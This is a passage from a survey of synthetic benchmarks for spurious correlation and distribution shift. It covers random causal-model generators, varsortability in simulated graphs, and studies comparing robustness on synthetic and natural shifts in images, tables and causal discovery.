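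In the training data, the link between template and relation has no exceptions, and there is only one environment. The dataset can therefore show that models learn this link, but it can't test whether IRM or a similar method would remove it.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models for the effect, using tasks from FLAN, a collection of fine-tuning instructions. On a sentiment task reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% with familiar templates to 36% with unfamiliar ones, and the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 85% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%. The researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it in its original wording, so a model that finds some phrasings harder for any reason would show a gap. They acknowledge that only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks.

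### Working back from a model's errors

All these designs start from a correlation that the designer chose. That is impractical for a large vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, because it is trained on much of the web and nobody can list the correlations in that data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from model errors and uses generated pictures to find their causes.

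Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In a typical case, the picture shows a person with an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. For each case, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 correlations.

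Comparing pictures with and without the umbrella is an imperfect intervention on $X_{sp}$, because the two sets come from separate descriptions and differ in other ways. With only ten pictures in each set, chance also affects the results. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on both sets, it would show a gap of 30 points or more in the required direction about 13% of the time. At least one of three independent models would do so about 35% of the time. In fact, 64% of the cases passed, so most of the correlations are probably real, but some may not be.

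Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier. On the 124 original pictures, the best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The selection kept only questions that GPT-4o had already failed, and other models tend to make the same mistakes, so scores below chance are less surprising. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The ordinary questions come with real pictures, so part of that gap may come from the use of generated images. Comparing the results with those on the generated pictures that lack the feature would have avoided this problem.

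Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the new correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though the test included only about 25 of them. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, which suggests that the model had also stopped using context that usually helps, such as an umbrella as a sign of rain.

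## Sampling random causal models for tables and data streams

So far, every dataset has come from a graph that someone drew by hand. As the cow program showed, a score on one such dataset is weak evidence about other datasets with the same graph, and even weaker evidence about other graphs. A designer can instead write a program that samples the graph, the functions and the noise at random, and run each method on many of the resulting datasets. A method's score is then an average over a distribution of causal models, which the designer has to choose.

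### The steps of a random generator

Ge, Arık and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability*, generated tables this way. They wanted to test a method that learns a causal graph in each environment and forces the part that predicts the label to be the same in all of them. Their program covers all but the last of these steps:

1. Draw a graph. They use either Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, or scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have most of the edges. To rule out loops, a program can put the nodes in a random order and point every edge from the earlier node to the later one.
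2. Choose the target. They pick a random node that has parents and make it the label Y. If it has too few parents, they add some.
3. Add spurious nodes. These are new children of Y.
4. Assign functions and noise. Every other node is a small neural network of its parents plus Gaussian, exponential or uniform noise. The network's weights come from the range 0.5 to 2, with either sign. The label is 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on its parents.
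5. Choose what E alters, and by how much. There are two to five environments. Each spurious node equals the label with probability r, and r differs between environments.
6. Sample the data. Each training environment has 1,000 examples. One test set keeps the training values of r, and the other draws new values uniformly between 0 and 1.
7. Hide some variables, so that the learner sees only part of the graph.

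Step 5 produces a correlation shift like the one in the cow program, but of random size. A rule that copies one spurious node is right with probability r, so its accuracy averages 50% over many shifted test sets. In a quarter of them, r is above 0.75, and a model that relies on the spurious node may lose little or no accuracy. The appendix also gives a second formula, in which the spurious node follows the label with probability r and is random otherwise. If "random" means a fair coin, the node matches the label at least half the time, so the correlation can weaken but never reverse.

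On the graphs with five input variables, an ordinary neural network had a mean squared error of 0.004 on both test sets, and two of the other methods did slightly better on shifted data than on unshifted. With nine input variables, the network's error rose from 0.006 to 0.031 under shift, while the method of Ge and colleagues stayed at 0.005. Ge and colleagues generated only ten datasets per graph size, which is few when the shift is random. They also report two different shifted errors for the ordinary network on the 20-variable graphs, 0.018 in one table and 0.094 in another.

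If the error of 0.004 is measured against labels of 0 and 1, it can be that low only when the label's probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1 (a constant probability of 0.996 would give 0.004). The parents then determine the label almost completely, which is close to the fully informative case, where a model gains little from using the spurious nodes. A hand-written design would set the label noise deliberately, but in a random generator it results from the weights, so the designer has to measure it afterwards.

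### Data streams with dependence over time

In a data stream, examples arrive one after another, and a classifier predicts each label before learning from it. Most generators for streams draw every example independently, even if they change the distribution now and then. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, add dependence between successive examples to a random causal model. A node without parents follows

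$$x^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,x^{(t-1)} + \alpha\,\theta^{(t)} + N^{(t)}, \qquad N^{(t)} = \rho\,N^{(t-1)} + \epsilon^{(t)},$$

where θ is a fresh draw from a normal or uniform distribution and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The first equation is a moving average, which keeps most of the previous value when α is small. The second gives the noise a memory of strength ρ. The other continuous nodes are functions of their parents plus the same kind of noise, so the dependence spreads through the graph to the label.

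Barboza and colleagues checked this with a standard test for serial correlation on a stream with five features. They found none without either mechanism. The moving average alone produced serial correlation in four features but not in the label, and the noise with ρ = 0.1 produced it in all five features and the label. Two real streams, of electricity and weather data, also had serial correlation in every column.

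The generator produces shifts by altering parts of the causal model:

- For a covariate shift, it changes the distribution from which the parentless nodes draw θ. A "local" shift does this for a single feature.
- For a "distributional" shift, it replaces functions in the graph, including the label's.
- For a "severe" shift, it swaps two classes in the label's output.

Each change can happen suddenly, in small steps, or over a period when old and new examples alternate. An old state of the graph can also return later.

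The names of these shifts are accurate only if the learner sees the right variables. Suppose Y is 1 when either a visible cause or a hidden cause is 1, and the hidden cause becomes more common, rising from 20% to 80% of examples. The program would count this as a covariate shift because it changed only a parentless node. But among examples whose visible cause is 0, the share with Y = 1 also rises from 20% to 80%. This matters for three of the eight test datasets, for which the researchers sampled graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and kept a random subset of the features. Replacing a function between two features can cause the opposite error, because it leaves the label's probability given its parents unchanged. The three small datasets avoid this error because every newly introduced shift also altered the label's own function.

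The experiments compared seven stream classifiers. In the first two datasets, with 2,500 examples and five features each, a covariate shift at the 500th example caused no visible drop in accuracy, while changes to the label's function did. Barboza and colleagues expected this, since a covariate shift does not change the causal relationships. The moving average may also have contributed. With α = 0.05, the mean of a parentless node covers half the distance to its new value in 14 examples and 95% in 59, so a one-step shift reaches the classifier gradually. The accuracy curve also averages over 100 examples, which could hide a brief dip. Covariate shifts did change the error on regression tasks from the same generator, so the result does not mean that such shifts are harmless in general.

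An adaptive random forest, which replaces a tree when it detects a change, had the best average rank. On the first dataset it reached 87.8%, compared with 59.1% for a single non-adaptive tree. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, reached 68.8% there, because it used the last 1,000 examples and the function that determines the label could change after 500. It did best on the fourth, fifth and sixth datasets, with 86.0% on the fourth. But when labels arrived 100 examples late and only for every second example, its accuracy on the fourth dataset fell to 30.0%. This may be because neighbouring examples tend to share a label, which makes the newest labels unusually helpful. A baseline that repeats the last label would show how much accuracy comes from this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

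### Training a model on drifting causal models

TabPFN is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that takes a labelled table and the rows to predict as input, and returns predictions without further training. It was itself trained on millions of synthetic tables, each from a different random causal model. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on changing causal models would enable it to handle distribution shift.

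To make one training table, their program samples a causal model and picks random nodes as the features and the label. It then divides the rows into successive time periods and selects a small share of the edges to change. A second random causal model takes the time as input and outputs the new weights of those edges, so several edges can drift together, along curves that continue beyond the training period. The network receives the labelled rows from the early periods and must predict the labels of rows from later periods. Because the program chooses the features, label and changing edges at random, the tables contain covariate shift, label shift, changes in the relation between features and label, and mixtures of these.

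Helli and colleagues trained the network on 30.72 million such tables and tested it on 18 datasets, eight synthetic and ten real. In each test, the network received the earlier periods and predicted the later ones. The baselines were the ordinary TabPFN, three methods based on decision trees (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM), and two neural-network methods, one of them ERM. They ran most baselines with time as a feature, without it, and on the last training period alone. The table shows results on the later periods, with the best baseline for each measure.

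| Test data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 0.754 | 0.665 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| | Calibration error | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| Real | Accuracy | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| | ROC AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| | Calibration error | 0.062 | 0.083 |

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks examples of one class above those of another, and calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The gains are large on the synthetic data, but on the real data ROC AUC improves by only 0.002, well within the confidence interval of ±0.01. The real-data gains in accuracy and calibration are more convincing. The overall improvement in ROC AUC across all 18 datasets, from 0.786 to 0.832, therefore comes mostly from the synthetic ones. Helli and colleagues suggest that the gains differ because the synthetic shifts are stronger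 on average and real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. Within the training period, the new model was slightly less accurate on real data than the ordinary TabPFN (0.814 against 0.822).

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested the drift-resilient TabPFN on datasets where a shift had significantly reduced the accuracy of the standard version. By the same criterion, the shift was still harmful on every dataset. The paper attributes this to the training tables, which simulate gradual change over time. These tables do not prepare the model for other kinds of shift, and a user cannot check in advance which kind will occur.

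Newer tabular models still train on data from sampled causal models, but generally without drift. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabICL trains on data from random causal models, TabFM on hundreds of millions of such datasets, and Mitra on data from a mixture of causal models and decision trees. Of the four tabular models whose generators Barboza and colleagues compare, only Drift-Resilient TabPFN trains on drifting data. They propose using their own stream generator to train a future model of this kind.

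### Declaring the class of models

An average over random causal models depends on which models the program tends to produce. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) requires the user to declare this in a "Space of Interest", which consists of a class of causal models, a class of questions and a class of data. The user sets properties of the causal models such as the number of variables, the density of edges, the share of hidden variables, the type of function and the noise. The program then samples models from this class, generates data, and computes the true answer to each question by simulating the intervention.

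Those questions concern causal effects, such as how much the average outcome would change if everyone received a treatment. All data come from one distribution, so the tool evaluates causal inference methods, not robustness to distribution shift. A shift benchmark could use the same kind of declaration, but it would also have to specify which mechanisms E may alter and by how much.

The declaration matters because the class of models sampled can change which method performs best. Panayiotou and colleagues compared four methods on 500 random models per class, with five questions each. On linear models, a method called DCM had the lowest mean error, 0.15, against 0.42 to 0.46 for the other three. One of those three, VACA, failed to return a number in 53% of cases, so its average is hard to interpret. When small neural networks replaced the linear functions, VACA had the lowest mean error, 0.009,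 and DCM had the highest, 0.028.

For discrete variables and sufficiently flexible functions, they also prove that the sampler can produce any dataset in the declared class with a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak in practice because the probability can be tiny. If a variable and its only parent each have four possible values, 24 of the 256 functions from parent to child are one-to-one, so a uniform draw picks one of these 9% of the time. With ten values each, it does so 0.04% of the time. A benchmark may therefore contain no one-to-one functions even though its sampler can produce them. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that linear models are similarly rare unless the user asks for them, and they provide a module that measures what the sampler has produced.

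### When variance reveals the causal order

Randomly sampled causal models can also reveal their causal order through the variances of their variables. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) studied benchmarks for causal discovery, the task of recovering a causal graph from data. They found that in commonly simulated graphs, variables further down the causal order tend to have larger variances, because each one accumulates its ancestors' variation and adds its own noise.

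The worked regression example is a chain of this kind. With $s^2=1$, its equations are

$$X_{inv} \leftarrow N(0,1),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_{inv}+N(0,1),\qquad X_{sp} \leftarrow Y+N(0,1),$$

and the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the columns by variance gives the causal order. We can then regress each variable on those before it. Y has a coefficient of 1 on $X_{inv}$, and $X_{sp}$ has coefficients of 0 on $X_{inv}$ and 1 on Y, which gives the two correct arrows and no others. The independences alone could not have done this, because the chain shares them with its reverse and with the fork $X_{inv} \leftarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$.

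Sorting by variance depends on the units. If someone records $X_{inv}$ in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100, and the sorted order is Y, $X_{sp}$, $X_{inv}$. The same regressions now return the fork, with the first arrow reversed, although the causal process has not changed.

Reisach and colleagues measure the effect by *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. All three directed paths in the chain (two single arrows and the path through both) do so, giving a varsortability of 1. After the change of units it is 1/3. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations with weights of either sign and magnitude between 0.5 and 2, and above 0.71 in common non-linear simulations. Sorting by variance and then regressing did as well on these benchmarks as the much more elaborate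 algorithms NOTEARS and GOLEM. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the graph, or even a graph with the same independences.

A shift test can have the same flaw. In the worked example, $X_{inv}$ has a lower variance than $X_{sp}$ at every noise level, so a rule that keeps the lower-variance column finds the invariant predictor without comparing environments. A method that happened to favour low-variance columns would appear to detect invariance.

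Standardizing the finished data may be only a partial remedy. It gives every column variance 1, which makes varsortability 0.5, the value for ties, but Reisach and colleagues show that a pattern in the covariances can survive. In the chain, the correlation between $X_{inv}$ and Y is 0.71 and that between Y and $X_{sp}$ is 0.82. If we extended the chain with the same weights and noise, the next correlation would be 0.87. Rescaling the columns does not change these correlations, so their increase along the chain could still help a method identify where the chain starts.

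*Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead standardizes each variable right after generating it, before computing its children, and uses this method to train a causal-discovery model on more than 100 million synthetic tasks. In the chain, Y then has variance 1 when it enters the equation for $X_{sp}$, and both correlations are 0.71. This removes the telltale increase, though one chain doesn't rule out a remaining pattern in denser graphs.

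In a shift test, this remedy can make a stable relation unstable if the program standardizes each environment separately. Suppose the environment raises the variance of $X_{inv}$ from 1 to 4 and leaves $Y \leftarrow X_{inv}+N(0,1)$ unchanged, which is a covariate shift. After separate standardization, the slope of $Y$ on $X_{inv}$ rises from 0.71 to 0.89. To avoid this, the designer can compute the scaling factors in one reference environment and use them in all the others.

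Standardizing also can't remove clues unrelated to scale. In the generator of Ge and colleagues, the spurious nodes take only the values 0 and 1, while the label's causes are continuous. According to the printed equations, a rule that discards every two-valued column would remove exactly the spurious features, with or without standardization. This doesn't mean their method relies on that difference, but the rule would be easy to run as a baseline, as Reisach and colleagues did with sorting. If the rule matches the methods under test, the benchmark results are not evidence that those methods do anything more sophisticated.

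## How far results on synthetic shifts hold for natural ones

A method's score on synthetic data is useful mainly for predicting how the method will perform under a *natural shift*, a distribution shift between datasets collected in the real world. Critics doubt these predictions because the dataset designer's choices may have determined the result, and because collected data have complications that a generator leaves out.

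### Whether the test assumes its answer

Whoever draws the graph also decides which feature will become unreliable, so a method derived from the same graph starts with an advantage. A small experiment by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, shows how much depends on that decision. They generate the label as

$$Y = a\,x + s\,b^\top r + N(0,1),$$

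where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of non-causal features and s sets the strength of their link to the label. They train linear regressions with s = 1. If s stays at 1 in the test, the regression on all features wins, and if s changes to −1, the regression on x alone wins.

If x and r are independent with mean zero and there is plenty of training data, the squared error is $1+(1-s)^2B$ with all features and $1+s^2B$ with x alone, where B is the variance of $b^\top r$. Using x alone therefore gives a lower error only when s is below one half.

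However, the causal predictor performed better because the experimenters chose to reverse s rather than a. Both x and r enter the label's equation in the same way, so nothing in the equation marks x as the cause, and changing s alters the label's own mechanism. If the test reversed a instead, both regressions would get worse by the same amount, and the one on all features would again perform better.

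The choice of training environments can matter just as much. Colored MNIST has three environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the methods' worst accuracy across environments stayed far below their median. When it matched 20% of the time, the worst accuracy came much closer to the median. This is because, with the 10% environment held out for testing, colour is right on 80% of the pooled training data in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the best rule for ERM follows colour in the first case, which fails on the held-out environment, and shape in the second.

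The usual reply is that circularity weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. A method that succeeds on data built to its own assumptions may succeed because those assumptions hold, but that can't explain a failure. For example, IRMv1 relied on the unstable input even more than ERM did in the two-input problem, although a perfectly invariant predictor was available. A designer can also make a pass harder to get by testing a method on a graph it was not derived from, as Kaur and colleagues did when they compared valid and invalid constraints. Neither kind of evidence shows how often real-world data resemble any of these graphs.

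### Unrecorded causes and unstable mechanisms

In collected data, the label usually has unrecorded causes. If their distribution changes, the relation between the recorded features and the label can change too, as in the data-stream example with a hidden cause. The invariance of a causal mechanism applies when all its inputs are observed, which Machlanski and colleagues consider rare in practice.

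This problem seems to be common in tabular data. The benchmark WhyShift (2023) drew attention to changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ in such data, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the evidence to 7,650 natural shifts between places, using three datasets on income, mobility and public health coverage. It notes that much more research deals with changes in $P(X)$, which dominate in vision and language. When $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the training data may contain little information about the target distribution. To address this, the paper uses a language model to turn each row into features. The model can also take in a description of the place, which can partly make up for missing variables.

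Collected data can also contain several shifts at once, or a causal relation that does not hold everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the example of class size. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. A method that looks for a mechanism common to both states may therefore find none.

A designer can imitate all of this by hiding columns, shifting two attributes together or letting the environment act on the label. The random generators in the previous section already hide variables. But the designer still has to choose how many variables to hide and how strongly they shift, because the graph doesn't specify either. Researchers therefore need to check against collected data whether synthetic results carry over.

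### Image classifiers under synthetic and natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest such check on images. It covers 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to mislead a model, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified pictures. They included ImageNetV2, which repeats the collection of the original ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

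A comparison of raw accuracies would be misleading here, because better classifiers tend to do better on everything. Across 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big),$$

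where β is the accuracy under shift that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have. A model on the trend line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

By this measure, robustness to synthetic shifts hardly predicted robustness to natural ones. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small: at best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

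The correlations are low partly because even the best models were only about two points above the trend on ImageNetV2, which left little to predict. Some models trained on synthetic shifts were further above the trend on other natural shifts. Models trained on adversarial attacks were 6.7 and 4.9 points above it on two tests that compare neighbouring video frames. But this training lowered their overall accuracy, and the versions based on ResNet-50 were on average less accurate on these tests than the same network without it. One model trained on artificially distorted pictures was 11.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

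Taori and colleagues did not use a causal graph, and their corruptions differ from the designs in the earlier sections. Artificial fog, for example, covers cows and camels alike, so it makes pictures look unfamiliar without reversing any feature's link to the label. This is a diversity shift. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore weak evidence about Colored MNIST or Waterbirds, where the designer ties a feature to the label.

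DomainBed comes closer to that comparison because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the same methods on Colored MNIST and six other image datasets. IRM's lead over ERM came entirely from Colored MNIST. This could mean that success on a designed correlation shift does not carry over to other datasets. It could also mean that the other datasets contain little correlation shift, which OoD-Bench's measurements support for several of them.

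### Causal features in real tables

If causal mechanisms are stable, a model trained only on the causes of the label should lose less accuracy in a new domain than one trained on all the features. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks that used collected data, without a designed shift. The tasks came from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each had a natural division into domains.

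For each task, they sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, education and former smoking count as *causal*. Obesity is only *arguably causal*, because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is *anticausal*, because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained a range of models on each set of features, tuned them on data from the training domains, and tested them in the new domain.

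Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains on all 16 tasks, up to error bars. On seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than that of models with causal features. The models with causal features had a smaller drop only on hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the majority label. On seven of the 16 tasks, they did little more than predict the majority label.

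On all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This is the most surprising result, because the anticausal features by themselves were of no significant use in the training domains, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

On the eight tasks with enough training domains, five methods designed for invariance, including IRM and REx, never beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes on only one of six tasks.

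This result is partly due to how few features counted as causal. Nastl and Hardt labelled only five of the 7,491 features in the two intensive-care tasks as causal, so the causal model lacked a great deal of information even before any shift. The arguably causal set, which has 1,445 features on those tasks, is a fairer comparison. On 15 of the 16 tasks, its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, but it did not outperform the full set on any of them.

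Mislabelled features are a less likely explanation. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but dispute how often its assumptions hold. Their synthetic experiments, like the worked regression, show that a model that uses all the features can do better when the changes are mild. They suggest a possible reason, which is that the best classifier in one domain is the best in all if the domains differ only by positive reweighting. This requires the weights to depend on the features alone, as under covariate shift. In the cow program, the test country is also a positive reweighting of the training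 countries, but the weights depend on the label too, and the best classifier there uses the landscape in the opposite way.

Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. On the income task, the relation to the label changed more for birthplace and race than for most other features, while it hardly changed for many non-causal features. They suspect wrong labels or hidden confounders, and conclude that the study shows a failure of the assumptions rather than of causal prediction. Nastl and Hardt say something similar. The plots are also only indirect evidence of instability, because they take one feature at a time. If income depends on race and schooling, and the distribution of schooling within each racial group differs between states, then average income by race can differ between states even when the full mechanism is the same.

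The two sides disagree more about what to conclude. Machlanski and colleagues criticize the study for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. But a user who selects features by measured stability no longer needs to know which of them are causes. Similarly, the 2025 paper *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* reports good results across domains for a version of its model restricted to direct causes, and better results for the version with all variables.

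### Causal discovery on protein measurements

Random causal models give a more direct test of whether results on synthetic data hold for natural data, because some methods are trained only on data from such models. One is AVICI, a neural network that takes a table of data and returns a causal graph. In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AVICI with PC, a classic algorithm that infers a graph from independence tests. They scored both methods by the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

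| Data | AVICI | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear with uniform noise | 75.6 | 60.9 |
| Simulated gene activity (SynTReN) | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| Measured proteins (Sachs) | 62.3 | 67.1 |

The Sachs data contain 853 measurements of 11 proteins, and the reference graph is a consensus among biologists. AVICI scored 97.8 on non-linear synthetic data similar to its training data, and more than 35 points lower on the proteins. PC's lead of about five points on this one dataset could easily be chance, because there are only 110 possible arrows. AVICI's drop is harder to dismiss, although mistakes in the reference graph would also lower the score.

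AVICI-type models had similar trouble even on synthetic data. Their scores fell when the test data came from a different kind of graph, function or noise than the training data, and fell most with new functions. They also fell when a model had seen each type of graph, function and noise in training but not the combination used in the test. A model may therefore fail on real data more because the data lie outside the generator's range than because they are real. Drift-Resilient TabPFN gained much less on real tables than on synthetic ones, which would fit this explanation.

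Deng and colleagues respond by fitting the generator to the test data. Their method starts from a rough graph for the test table, makes many small changes to it and keeps a range of graphs that fit well. It estimates each graph's functions and noise from the table, samples new synthetic tables and trains a fresh model on them. They report better results than both AVICI-style pretraining and the classic algorithms on synthetic, simulated and real data. Someone designing a shift test could similarly fit equations to a field dataset and then alter one of them. The altered data would look more like field data, but the intervention would still be unrealistic if the fitted graph were wrong.

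### Where synthetic scores track real ones

Studies that compare raw scores give more encouraging results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes validation images altered with 15 artificial corruptions, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

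Scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes, and at 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. For the overlap between predicted and true regions, the standard measure in this field, the correlation with the average over all corruptions was 0.76. Correlations for individual corruptions varied much more.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
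|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. So a corruption's name, or its resemblance to the real condition, is a poor guide to whether it can stand in for that condition. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the averages that synthetic corruptions can replace collecting real-world images, but this seems too strong for anyone concerned with fog or darkness.

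These correlations are consistent with the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Taori and colleagues subtract the part of a model's score that its ordinary accuracy predicts, while Agnihotri and colleagues do not. Suppose accuracy on clean pictures varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the synthetic and real tests each add independent variation of 5 points. The correlation between the two test scores is then $100/(100+25) = 0.80$, even though robustness to one is unrelated to robustness to the other. A correlation of that size can help someone choose among existing models, but it does not show that a technique which improves robustness to artificial snow will help in real snow.

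*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generated faces can replace photographs of real people, which raise privacy problems. The researchers ran 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic and seven real datasets and compared the results on several error measures. The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.90 with the real benchmarks and an average rank correlation of 0.87. The real benchmarks do not agree perfectly with each other either. On the strictest measure, the share of genuine matches missed when no false match is allowed, MorphFace agreed with the real sets slightly better than any real set agreed with the others.

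Other synthetic sets did badly. ControlFace10k was built specifically for evaluation, but its rank correlation was −0.52, so it tended to rank the models in reverse order. Statistical similarity to real pictures was not enough to identify the good sets. CemiFace was closer to the real pictures than Vec2Face, but its rank correlation was only 0.65. Even the best sets were better at ranking models than at predicting the size of their errors. The accuracy figures from these sets were off by about three points on average, and by 24 on the strictest measure.

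The agreement may be somewhat inflated. Seven of the 24 models had trained entirely on synthetic faces, some on faces from Vec2Face's generator, which might help those models on the Vec2Face test. MorphFace and Vec2Face are also the best of 12 candidates on these 24 models, and would probably do a little worse on new ones.

Neither the segmentation study nor the face study uses a causal graph or ties a feature to the label. They support using synthetic images to rank models, but do not establish that a method that ignores a designed spurious feature will also ignore a natural one.

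### Whether natural benchmarks test spurious correlation

The studies that count against synthetic tests treat natural benchmarks as the standard, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) challenge that standard in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They question benchmarks that show *accuracy on the line*, the pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy under shift. The ImageNetV2 results of Taori and colleagues fit this pattern almost perfectly. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if models were relying on harmful spurious features, some gains in accuracy on the training distribution should come with lower accuracy under shift. The absence of this trade-off suggests that the benchmarks contain no shift that makes the spurious features harmful.

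The cow program makes the argument concrete. Consider a range of models that follow the landscape in a fraction q of pictures and the shape in the rest. On the pooled training countries, their accuracy in percent is $75 + 10q$. In a test country where the landscape fits the label with probability p, it is

$$75 + (100p - 75)\,q.$$

If p = 0.8, each extra point of training accuracy raises test accuracy by half a point, so ERM looks like the best method. If p = 0.1, each extra point lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. The models depend on the landscape equally in both cases, but the harm is visible only in the second. The relationship turns negative when p falls below 0.75, where the landscape becomes less reliable than the shape.

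An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024), gives a similar condition for a useful benchmark. In the test data, the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive relation between the two accuracies.

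A pooled test set can hide a reversal that affects only some of its pictures. In the cow program, suppose 85% of the test pictures come from places where the landscape fits the label 90% of the time, and 15% from places where it fits 10% of the time. The overall fit is then 78%, and the line still rises slightly, although it falls as steeply as before among the 15%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. It reports subsets in which higher ordinary accuracy predicted lower accuracy under shift, and some of these made up more than half of the test set.

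A search like this needs care, because a large test set will always contain some pictures that better models happen to get wrong. The subsets are more convincing if they have a common theme, as Salaudeen and colleagues report, and if the pattern holds for models that were not used in the search.

If natural benchmarks rarely contain harmful reversals, ERM's good record on them does not show that it would perform well under one. This weakens the case against synthetic tests but does not make a positive case for them. Admitting only benchmarks with a reversal would bring back the circularity, because methods that discard spurious features do well under that condition. Users need to know how often such reversals occur in deployment, and a benchmark selected for containing one cannot measure that.

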